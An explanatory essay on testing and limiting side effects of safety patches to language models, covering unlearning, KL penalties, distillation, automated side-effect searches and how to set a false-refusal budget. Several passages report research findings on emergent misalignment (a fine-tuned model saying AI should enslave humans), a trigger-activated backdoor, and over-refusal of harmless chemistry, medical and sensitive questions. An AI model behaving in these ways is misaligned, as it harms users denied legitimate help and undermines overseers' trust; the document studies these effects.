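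Protecting knowledge similar to what a model has forgotten can bring the forgotten knowledge back. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model relearned it when they repaired accuracy on similar retained items. Ko and colleagues had the same problem when they trained an unlearned model on the holes they had found. One version raised the average score on harmless questions near the target from 3.5 to 7.2, but the model then gave harmful replies to 90% of the prompts it was supposed to have unlearned. Another version kept harmful replies to 10%, but a new search still found many holes. Three rounds of adding the holes to the retain set and unlearning again did not end the problem either. A developer who changes the retain set therefore has to retest both the fix and its side effects.

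The examples in the retain set can't also serve as the test. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, the TruthfulQA scores probably rose because the models had trained on those questions. Before training, a developer should divide the neighbours by subject, putting some subjects in the retain set and keeping the others for the test. Dividing by subject matters because a reworded copy of a retain question is barely a new question. For the pistol patch, questions about quieting lawnmowers could go into the retain set, and questions about quieting generators and power drills into the test. The developer then uses the limit on the retain loss to guide training, and a limit on lost answers to the held-out questions to decide whether to release the patch.

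Some of the held-out questions should mention the removed subject. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4% when a question about hazardous knowledge came before each harmless one, where guessing would score 25%. The model answered chlorophyll when asked which pigment makes plants green, but replied "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface about biosecurity. As with prompts that mention an edited fact, the old model has to take the same test, in case the extra text itself lowers scores. The extra text is unlikely to explain the whole drop here, because a model unlearned with Ling and colleagues' own method, which moves activations on forget texts towards those on nearby retain texts, scored 43.0% on the same prompts.

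## Fine-tuning under a limit, and changes nobody thought to test

Fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, so it can cause side effects in any subject. A developer can limit them by comparing the patched model with the old one during training.

### A price on moving away from the old model

In reinforcement learning, a common way to keep the model close to its starting point is to subtract a penalty from the score of its replies:

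$$\max_{M^{+}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\text{KL}\big(M^{+}(x)\,\|\,M(x)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward for reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *β* is the penalty for each nat of KL divergence between the two models' replies. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used a *β* of 0.05, so a divergence of 2 nats cancelled a tenth of the reward for a correct reply.

Under the best possible trade-off, each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, and a refusal gets a reward of 1 while any other reply gets 0.

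| *β* | Refusals after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |

A strong penalty on the target prompts therefore mostly prevents the fix. The penalty makes more sense on prompts outside the target, where any change is unintended. Even there, *β* sets how heavily change is penalised but doesn't cap it, and the same is true of the fixed weight in unlearning.

### A limit on changed answers

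*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) argues for stating the limit directly instead of using penalties. With several penalties, each weight affects what the others achieve, whereas a limit of 2% means the same however many other limits there are. The paper trains classifiers to be as accurate as possible while changing no more than a set share of the old model's decisions. A second version, called loss-only churn, limits only changes to decisions that used to be correct, which are negative flips. It requires labelled examples, while the first version works on unlabelled ones.

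A developer can set different limits for different groups of inputs. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a classifier used worldwide, with a tight limit in Norway, where checking changes costs more, and a looser one in Vietnam. They also suggest requiring high accuracy on a small set of "egregious examples" that the model must never get wrong. For a safety patch, this set could include emergency medical questions that the model must still answer.

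Training under such a limit is difficult because the number of changed decisions moves in jumps. A tiny adjustment to the weights usually changes no decisions, so the count doesn't show which direction to adjust them. Cotter and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the count to adjust the model, and the true count to adjust how strongly training enforces the limit. Their guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, with at most one more model than there are limits. A deployed mixture could answer the same question differently at different times, which adds to the noise floor. They also offer a version that produces a single model, but without the guarantee.

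### Distillation from the old model

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's probabilities. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) proved that distilling from the old model amounts to training the new one under a churn limit, if churn is defined as the average divergence between the two models' probabilities.

The idea takes only a few lines of algebra. For one input, let *t* be the true proportions of the labels, *g* the old model's probabilities and *h* the new model's. The new model should have a low cross-entropy on the labels and a low KL divergence from the old model. If *μ* is the weight that enforces the limit, the sum to minimise is

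$$-\sum_y t_y\ln h_y+\mu\sum_y g_y\ln\frac{g_y}{h_y}=-\sum_y (t_y+\mu g_y)\ln h_y+\text{a constant}$$

Apart from a constant factor, the right-hand side is the ordinary training loss for labels that mix *t* and *g*. The best new model therefore predicts

$$h=\lambda t+(1-\lambda)g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+\mu}$$

A developer can get the same result by mixing the old model's probabilities into the training labels and training as usual. Jiang and colleagues train one model for each of several values of *λ* and keep the most accurate one that meets the limit.

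Suppose people label 90% of a certain kind of post as abusive, and the old model gives "abusive" a probability of 20%. With *λ* at 0.25, the new model gives 37.5%, a divergence of 0.07 nats. With *λ* at 0.5, it gives 55%, a divergence of 0.26 nats, which a limit of 0.1 nats would rule out. If the software acts on the more probable label, the change to 37.5% alters no decisions, while the change to 55% alters the decision on every post of this kind, so the limit still doesn't measure how many decisions change.

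The result holds only if the loss and the divergence come from the same scoring rule, as cross-entropy and KL do, and predicting the true proportions gives the best score under that rule. The simple formula also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. For a limited family of models, the guarantee requires that any average of two models in the family also belongs to it, which is false for neural networks with a fixed architecture. A model that meets the limit on the training sample may slightly exceed it on new inputs, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

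If the same *λ* applies to every input, the old model's mistakes also weaken the fix. By the same algebra, a developer can count churn only outside the target by using the corrected labels alone on the target and mixing in the old model's probabilities elsewhere. Going further and ignoring the old model wherever it was wrong may be a mistake. Cormier and colleagues' earlier method did this, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it reduced churn considerably less than plain distillation did.

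Evidence from language models, which write text instead of choosing labels, also favours distillation over a penalty. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught four open models new facts from documents. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score by nearly 15 points on a test of following instructions and by more than 25 on mathematics. Across models, fine-tuning with a KL penalty did roughly as much damage.

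Training with their own method, DiSC, lowered scores by less than five points on each test and taught the new facts better. A frozen copy of the old model reads the start of a document and predicts the next sentence. The new model is trained to give the same probabilities without having read the start, so it has to learn what the document says. Earlier researchers had used this approach to make a model behave as if a set of principles were always in its prompt. A safety patch could work similarly. The new model would be trained to match the old model on everything except the pistol request, where it would match a copy of the old model that had been told to refuse.

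Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to skills that models had gained late in training, after learning to predict general text. Gains on a test during this later training had a correlation of about 0.9 with losses after fine-tuning. Models usually learn to refuse harmful requests late in training too, so fine-tuning a model to fix one safety fault may weaken other safeguards, though this experiment did not test refusals.

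### Whether distance predicts damage

All these methods assume that a model that stays close to the old one keeps more of its abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, with dozens of settings. At equal skill on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less than models trained on written answers. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence from the old model, measured only on prompts from the new task. If this relationship held generally, a developer could estimate side effects without listing the abilities at risk.

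Most of the detailed evidence comes from a much smaller experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the right kind as an answer, and measured how well it still recognised clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure accounts for.

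| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, old model first | 0.96 |
| KL, new model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The researchers also worked out which labels would solve the odd-even task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they deliberately reduced the KL divergence and forgetting fell.

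For the language models, R² was 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends the measure for estimating forgetting and quotes only the 0.96 figure.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link. They trained models on one task, then measured the average drop on others, including two safety tests. Across their runs, the correlation between KL and the drop was 0.52. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with KL first and the drop in percentage points second.

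| Training method | Following instructions | Exam questions | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the old model's own correct answers | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the smallest drop every time, both here and in a small Llama model. But in four of the six comparisons between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL caused less forgetting. The loss that goes with a given KL also varies between tasks. A KL of 3.0 went with a loss of 14 points on one task, and a KL of 34.9 with a loss of less than one point on another. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a moderate link between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on the other, though from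 only six data points.

KL on the new task can therefore distinguish a training method that does little damage from one that does a lot, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar patches did less. There is also no basis for a universal limit such as "no more than 5 nats". Shenfeld and colleagues say that nobody has tested the link between KL and damage at the scale of the largest models.

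For a safety patch there is a further difficulty, since a successful fix has to change behaviour on the target. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which takes the link between KL and forgetting as an assumption, separates the change needed for success from the rest. If the share of acceptable replies rises from *z* to *a*, the KL with the old model first is at least

$$z\ln\frac{z}{a}+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-a}$$

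Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request 30% of the time. Raising refusals to 99% requires a KL of at least 2.6 nats, and raising them to 99.9% requires at least 4.2. The better fix has the higher KL even if neither patch changes anything else. A developer who wants to use KL on the target as a warning should subtract this minimum first. The remainder measures change within each kind of reply, with 30% of the weight on how the model words its refusals and 70% on what it says when it doesn't refuse.

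The two research groups agree that how far a model moves depends largely on whether it wrote its own training examples. Reinforcement learning uses the model's current replies, to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and when Chen and colleagues removed theirs, forgetting stayed about the same except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little forgetting when Chen and colleagues had the model write new examples before each pass through the data. A developer could do the same with refusals if the model already refuses some of the target requests, but if it never refuses them, reinforcement learning has no refusals to reward.

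### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

The content of the examples can matter as much as their source. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

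In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The broad misalignment disappeared, although the code was just as insecure. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the assistant's intentions, which then affected its answers on other subjects.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Experts surveyed before Betley and colleagues published had not expected the result, so a list of tests drawn up by experts might well have missed it. Soligo and colleagues (2026) kept the bad behaviour within the subject of the training data by adding a KL term, which penalises divergence from the old model. This supports keeping a fine-tuned model close to the old one, but the researchers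 already knew what kind of spread they had to prevent.

This experiment shows that a model can learn a general lesson from narrow examples, but it doesn't predict the effects of a safety patch, which uses examples of good conduct. A thousand refusals of questions about weapons made from household materials might teach a model to refuse to help make such weapons, or to distrust people who ask about household materials.

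### When the benchmark or the judge decides the result

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, according to several earlier studies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that this conclusion can depend on how researchers measure safety. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics, and gave them 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections.

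After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on one collection, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent, although the same judge scored both. A developer who tested on only one collection would have reported either an improvement or a loss, depending on which one they used.

Changing the judge could also reverse a trend. As Llama 1B trained on general instructions, the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 classified as harmful fell, while the share that SORRY-Bench's own judge classified as compliant mostly rose. The two measures differ because a reply can comply with a dangerous request by giving safe, general information. Anyone setting a budget for lost safeguards should specify whether it limits harmful replies or compliant ones.

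Some of the replies counted as harmful were nonsense. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen 4B often replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as unsafe, and the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% in the most accurate version of the model. A one-letter reply shows a serious loss of ability, but it doesn't help someone planning a crime. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring perplexity alongside safety. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends a second judge that checks whether the reply carries out the harmful request.

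Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, so a developer should test the version users will get rather than an earlier one.

### Searching for changes without a list

Every test so far starts with someone deciding what to look for. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, start with the replies instead:

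1. The old and changed models answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by subject. The largest collection has 135 groups, each with 1,000 statements about a trait such as agreeableness or a desire for power. The models say in their own words whether they would make each statement.
2. For each group, a strong language model reads 20 replies from each model and writes a short description of how they differ.
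3. A second language model receives the description and one reply to a prompt that the first did not see. Without knowing which model wrote the reply, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the old model.
4. The description counts as validated if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for multiple testing.
5. The strong model summarises the validated descriptions as a list of themes.

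The measure of separation, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the old model scores higher than one from the changed model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Pope and colleagues first created differences between copies of a model by secretly instructing one copy to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism. In every run, the search identified all 36 personas from prompts about other traits.

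The next experiment used ROME to make ten factual edits to Llama 3 8B, including one that changed a man's place of death to Tirana, Albania. On ordinary yes-or-no tests of the 135 traits, the model's probability of agreeing shifted by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points. The search validated 41 of 135 proposed differences, averaged over three runs. On a collection of unfinished sentences, it validated 37 of 50.

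Some of the changes clearly resembled the edits. The edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. It also tended to turn conversations into questionnaires or diagnoses, and more often endorsed dominance or justified deception. The yes-or-no tests missed these changes because they measured only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not what the model would go on to write.

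Many of the 41 validated descriptions overlap, and their average AUC was 0.63, so the judge could only modestly separate the models. The descriptions therefore don't mean that 30% of the model's behaviour changed. A description may combine several differences, and the test validates it as a whole. The judge might have identified the edited model by its references to Albania even if a claim about deception in the same description was wrong. A developer should test the alarming claims separately.

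Pope and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with a version that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. The search found side effects only with the unfinished sentences, where it validated ten of 50 differences, compared with none of 135 on the trait prompts. The unlearned model left more blanks and made more factual errors, though the effect was mild.

At about ten cents per proposed difference, the 200 proposals for the edited model cost around $20 in fees for the outside models. This method is cheap enough to run alongside any limit on average change, and a developer has good reason to do so, because an average doesn't show what a new behaviour is or whether it is dangerous.

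### What a search can miss

The number of validated differences depends on the judge. The main judge validated an average of 29 for the edited model across the three prompt collections, while two other judges averaged 14 and 17. By all three judges' results, the edits caused more change than the unlearning. A developer can check for false alarms by running the same search on two sets of replies from the old model.

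Rare changes are harder to find. If a new behaviour appears in 1% of replies, there is only an 18% chance that the 20 replies shown to the first language model include an example. Even if they do, a judge that recognised the behaviour perfectly would reach an AUC of only 0.505. The edited model's weakest validated difference on the trait prompts had an AUC of about 0.59. A behaviour would have to appear in about one reply in six to reach that level by itself. The misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues found on their selected questions were just common enough. The descriptions that fail validation are therefore worth reading, in case a rare but serious change is among them.

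More prompts and longer replies would help, but some changes appear only under conditions that nobody would think to test. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger phrase. Its broad misalignment also appeared only with the trigger, so tests without the phrase would have missed it, however many prompts they included. A developer can report which prompts it tested and how common a change had to be for the tests to detect it, but it cannot rule out other changes.

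## How large the limit should be

Tests can show how many harmless requests a patch blocks, but somebody has to decide how many are too many. A developer could allow no losses, or weigh the harm the patch prevents against the harm it causes. It could also set a separate limit for each kind of loss and ban some losses outright, or accept a looser limit for a short time when a fault is urgent.

### No regression at all

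On the strictest view, a patch must not break anything that worked. This view assumes that users depend on the old model's working answers, that developers are more responsible for new harm than for an existing fault, and that developers could avoid side effects by working on the patch for longer.

A limit of zero makes most sense for a short list of tasks where a single failure could be very serious and people can check every answer, such as explaining how to give chest compressions or what to do after a child swallows bleach. It also prevents anyone from dismissing a loss as small after the fact.

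A limit of zero is unworkable as a rule for all behaviour because even an unpatched model would exceed it through run-to-run noise. A zero limit is also easier to pass with a weaker test. Suppose a patch adds refusals on 0.02% of ordinary requests. A test with 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of finding none of these refusals, while a test with 20,000 has only a 2% chance.

The premise about responsibility is doubtful too. Once a developer knows that its model explains how to silence a pistol, leaving the model unpatched is also a decision, and other people bear the consequences.

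### Weighing harm prevented against harm caused

A developer can instead release a patch if it prevents more harm than it causes. This assumes that both harms can be measured on one scale, and that a gain for some people can make up for a loss to others. The main advantage is that the developer has to consider both kinds of error and say how bad each one is.

Take an invented service with 10 million requests a day and a patch for the pistol request.

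| Requests | Number per day | Effect of the patch | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 100 | Harmful answers fall from 60% to 10% | 50 fewer harmful answers |
| Benign neighbours | 20,000 | Refusals rise from 1% to 6% | 1,000 more refusals |
| Everything else | 9,979,900 | Refusals rise by 0.02 points | About 2,000 more refusals |

The patch adds about 3,000 false refusals and prevents 50 harmful answers, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is worse than about 60 false refusals. Two thirds of the false refusals come from the last row, where the patch affects only one request in 5,000.

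Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, give a general formula for this break-even weight:

$$k^*=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\Delta_{\text{benign}}}{\Delta_{\text{harmful}}}$$

Here *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, Δ_benign is the rise in refusals of harmless requests, and Δ_harmful is the fall in harmful answers. In the example, *π* is 0.001%, Δ_benign is 0.03 percentage points across all harmless requests, and Δ_harmful is 50 percentage points, which again gives about 60.

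The formula comes from a study of an odd side effect in models that accept pictures. Attaching a blank white image to a written request made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse 63 of 100 harmless but sensitive requests, up from 12. It also reduced harmful answers from 18 in 100 to none. If 1% of sensitive requests are harmful, a harmful answer has to be 280 times as bad as a false refusal for the change to be worthwhile. If 0.1% are harmful, it has to be 2,800 times as bad. The ratio of added false refusals to prevented harmful answers varied by a factor of only 2.4 across three models, so the result depends mainly on how common harmful requests are. A developer has to estimate that from real traffic, because a benchmark can't show it.

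*OPIUM* (2026) reports results for an actual refusal vector on Qwen2.5-7B. The vector cut harmful answers from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. The two drops are almost equal, so if there were 200 of these harmless requests for every harmful one, as in the invented service, the vector would prevent about 194 full answers to harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. Some of those requests would still get partial answers, which are a smaller loss than refusals.

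### How the verdict changes

The weight given to a harmful answer depends on its severity. If a patch causes 60 false refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, and each refusal wastes two minutes of someone's time, then preventing one harmful answer wastes two hours. The patch is worthwhile if the average harmful answer does more damage than that, which a tasteless joke probably doesn't. Instructions for a weapon could do far more. If a death takes away 40 years of life, or about 350,000 hours, the harm prevented equals the time wasted when one in 175,000 of the prevented answers would have led to a death.

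Many people would reject this calculation because they believe that no number of small annoyances can be as bad as a death. Here, that belief favours the patch even more strongly. But false refusals can also be dangerous, for example when someone asks how to check that a gun is unloaded.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which keeps the change from the row above and adds to it. Harm is measured in ordinary false refusals per day.

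| Assumption | Harmful answers prevented | Cost of refusals | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Ten of the refusals are each 500 times as bad as the rest | 50 | 7,990 | 160 |
| There are only 30 target requests a day | 15 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Refusals elsewhere rise by 0.0024 points | 50 | 1,240 | 25 |
| Refusals elsewhere rise by 0.072 points | 50 | 8,210 | 164 |
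| 80% of blocked misusers rephrase and succeed | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 80% of blocked harmless users also succeed on a second try, at a tenth of the cost | 10 | 840 | 84 |

The two figures for refusals elsewhere are the ends of a 95% confidence interval for a test that finds two new refusals in 10,000 ordinary prompts. Even if the test found none, the rule of three implies that the refusal rate could still rise by as much as 0.03 percentage points, or 3,000 refusals a day. A developer who considers a harmful answer 100 times as bad as a false refusal would release the patch in the original case but hold it back in four of the other six.

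Rephrasing may matter most, because the people the patch is meant to stop have the strongest reason to try again. The calculation should therefore count a harmful answer as prevented only if the user never obtains it, even after rephrasing the request. The patch prevents even less harm if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

The developer also has to decide how strong to make the patch. Suppose a stronger version cuts harmful answers to the target from 10% to 5% but raises refusals among neighbours from 6% to 10%. It prevents five more harmful answers and adds 800 refusals, or 160 for each harmful answer prevented. The stronger patch as a whole has a break-even weight of only 69, so a developer using a weight of 100 might approve it without noticing that the added refusals outweigh the additional harmful answers prevented. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similarly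 steep rise in side effects in image classifiers. As removal of an ability neared completion, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point drop in accuracy on a control task.

The main objection to weighing benefits against harms is that nobody knows the right weight. A team that wants to release its patch can choose a weight of 100 instead of 50 and report that the patch does more good than harm. Even a total calculated in good faith doesn't show who is harmed, because a thousand refusals count the same whether they are spread over a million people or concentrated in one small group.

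### Separate limits, with some losses banned

A third approach sets a limit for each kind of loss, so that a gain in one area can't offset serious damage in another. It also bans a few losses outright, such as the model refusing to say what to do after an overdose. The premise is that some losses are too serious to trade for gains elsewhere, or too hard to compare. The strongest argument for this approach is that a mistake in one weight can do only limited damage, because each limit still applies.

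Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used separate limits at Anthropic for filters that check a model's requests and replies for help with chemical weapons. They chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within three limits:

- at most 0.5 points more than without the filters on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats
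- at most 5% of single requests from WildChat
- at most 5 points more than without the filters on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful

A fixed limit does not depend on how much good a patch does. Under a limit of 5 points, a patch that raises refusals among neighbours by 4.9 points would pass even if it prevented only one harmful answer, while one that raises them by 5.1 points would fail even if it prevented a thousand. A developer can avoid the first mistake by also requiring a patch's benefits to outweigh its harms. The second mistake comes with having a limit, but the developer can reduce it by reworking the patch or using a temporary exemption.

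To enforce a complete ban, the developer can block any patch that fails a question on the critical list, but a patch that passes could still cause a banned failure in use. A long list of bans also brings back the problems of the no-regression rule, so the bans should cover only losses that the developer wouldn't accept even for a large safety gain.

### A looser limit for urgent fixes

A fault keeps doing damage while developers wait for a better patch. This is the case for allowing more side effects in an emergency, provided the exemption ends on a fixed date.

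Suppose the example patch is ready today, and a better one, which prevents the same 50 harmful answers a day but adds only 1,000 refusals instead of 3,000, will take two weeks. With a weight of 100, preventing those answers is worth 5,000 refusals a day, so releasing the first patch now brings a net gain equivalent to avoiding 2,000 refusals a day, or 28,000 over the two weeks. If the developer then keeps the first patch instead of switching, it causes 2,000 more refusals a day than the better one would, which cancels the gain after another two weeks.

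The expiry date is therefore essential, but it is hard to enforce. Withdrawing the first patch before the second is ready would bring back the unsafe answers, so the team will be tempted to extend the exemption repeatedly. Teams may also start calling ordinary fixes urgent. One remedy is for someone outside the team to approve any extension, using new measurements of how much the patch is harming users. The exemption should never cover losses on the banned list, since an emergency in one area doesn't make it safer to refuse overdose questions.

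### When the losses fall on one group

A small average rise in refusals can still affect some users heavily. Suppose 400 gunsmiths send 8,000 of the 20,000 neighbouring requests and receive 800 of the 1,000 new refusals. Each gunsmith then gets two extra refusals a day, while the service's overall refusal rate rises by only 0.03 percentage points.

The chemical-weapons filters had a similarly uneven effect. They raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but blocked 3.4% of everyday chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Sharma and colleagues also found that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions. The filters might have made the model much less useful to a research chemist, though a student with simple homework would rarely have noticed them.

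The blank-image experiment followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2% of neutral requests with or without the image, but with the image it refused more harmless questions about subjects such as privacy, self-harm and violence. In a second sample, drawn evenly from ten subjects, refusals of harmless questions about deception rose from 6.7% to 86.7%.

The limit should probably not be looser in subjects where harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, describe a method that teaches a model to refuse one category of request by changing a small part of its weights. They set the strength of each edit so that the model refused as many harmful requests as possible but fewer than 10% of harmless ones. For health and law, which they call grey areas, they relaxed this limit to 15%. That may be reasonable for comparing methods, but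 in a deployed model it would give the least protection to people with medical or legal problems, who may have the most to lose from a refusal.

A separate limit for each large group of affected users would prevent this, though groups of a few dozen people may send too few requests for a reliable test. If a profession's ordinary questions are nearly the same as the dangerous ones, every patch may exceed the limit. The developer could then offer verified members of the profession a version without the patch, but it would have to check who they are and accept that some will misuse that version.

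### Who should decide

The team that wrote the patch is badly placed to choose the limit, because it wants to see its work released. The company as a whole has mixed incentives. False refusals annoy its customers, while the victims of a harmful answer may not be customers. But a single harmful answer can draw news coverage that false refusals won't, even if thousands of people can't get help with something like a lawnmower.

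Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of weight to whoever deploys the model. This is understandable, since researchers can't know what a company's users need, but it leaves the decision with the party that has these mixed incentives. It would be better for people who study the misuse in question to estimate its severity, and for members of the affected professions to say how much a refusal harms them. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the release would then set the weight and the limits before seeing the test results.

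The developer should also publish the weight. Outsiders can't judge whether 3,000 extra refusals a day is too many unless they know what the developer thinks it gained in return. Gunsmiths and victims of gun crime could then dispute the weight, whether it is 60 or 1,000.

### Deriving a margin as drug regulators do

Drug regulators also have to decide how much worse a new drug may be than an existing one. When an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to test a new drug against a placebo, so researchers test whether it is much worse than the existing treatment. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which is still the US regulator's final guidance, sets the limit, called the margin, in two steps. The first is to estimate *M*₁, the whole benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, cautiously from earlier trials. The second is to choose *M*₂,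 the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept.

The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that an existing drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, so *M*₁ was 2.1. A new drug had to preserve at least half of this benefit, so *M*₂ was 1.05 points. The trial of reteplase ruled out a loss that large, and the FDA approved the drug. Even though the loss was measured in deaths, the margin allowed up to about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

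If the method is applied directly to the neighbours of the pistol request, the limit depends almost entirely on what fraction of the old model's benefit must be preserved. The old model answers 99% of these requests, and without a model none would be answered, so *M*₁ is 99 points. Preserving half of that benefit would allow refusals to rise by 49.5 points. Preserving 95% would allow a rise of 4.95 points, slightly less than the invented patch's 5.

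It is more useful to start from the benefit of the patch itself:

1. Estimate the harmful answers prevented each day and take the lower confidence bound. Suppose that the estimate is 50 and the bound is 40.
2. Multiply by the weight. At 100 false refusals per harmful answer, the benefit is worth 4,000 refusals a day.
3. Choose how much of the benefit must remain after subtracting the side effects. Preserving half leaves room for 2,000 refusals a day.

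In symbols, with *H* for the lower bound on harmful answers prevented, *w* for the weight and *f* for the fraction to preserve,

$$\text{side effects allowed}=(1-f)\,w\,H$$

The invented patch adds about 3,000 refusals, so it fails this limit even though its benefits outweigh its harms. The limit deliberately includes a margin for errors in the weight and for misusers who find another way.

Choosing a half is a judgement, both in medicine and for AI patches. In comments on the FDA's earlier draft, EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, called the decision about *M*₂ subjective and often poorly understood, and asked the agency to require only *M*₁. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version kept the definition the industry had criticised. The EMA, the European Union's drug regulator, says no rule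 can cover every clinical situation and that researchers must always justify the margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. A developer can adopt this requirement to justify the margin, although it can't take the number itself from medicine.

The FDA's method for drug trials is an imperfect model for safety patches, partly because it assumes that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. People who want harmful answers adapt to a patch, so last month's estimate of 40 prevented answers may be far too high next month. If the true figure drops to 10, the same calculation gives a limit of 500 refusals a day instead of 2,000.

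The reteplase trial also differs from a safety patch in who is affected. In the trial, patients with the same illness faced both the possible benefit and the possible loss. A patch mainly protects potential victims, while other people receive the refusals, so preserving half of the total benefit doesn't make the trade fair to each group. The FDA guidance also excludes using these trials to assess a drug's safety, and a patch's side effects may themselves be safety failures, such as new answers to other dangerous requests. However, a draft EMA guideline extends the approach to comparing risks.

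The FDA guidance warns that careless work in a non-inferiority trial can hide a real difference and help a worse drug pass, whereas in most trials it makes it harder to show that a drug is effective. The same risk applies to testing patches. A judge that misses half of all refusals would measure a 5-point rise in refusals as 2.5 points, and the patch would pass a 3-point limit.

### Limits that researchers have used

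Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced a way to remove an ability from a model by fine-tuning a copy on a task, calculating how the weights changed, and subtracting a multiple of that change from the original model. For image classifiers, they used the largest multiple that preserved at least 95% of the original accuracy on a control task. For one model with an original accuracy of 75.5%, this meant accuracy could fall to 71.7%. The edited models averaged 72.9%.

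They gave no reason for choosing 95%. The rule lets researchers compare methods at a similar loss of accuracy, as any fixed number would, but it doesn't measure how much loss users could tolerate. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the same 95% three years later, which suggests that it has become a convention.

For language models, Ilharco and colleagues allowed perplexity to rise by up to 0.5 points, also without explanation. In percentage terms, this limit is stricter for a weaker model. A rise of 0.5 is 3% for GPT-2 Large, which started at 16.4, and 2% for the weaker GPT-2 Small, which started at 25.2.

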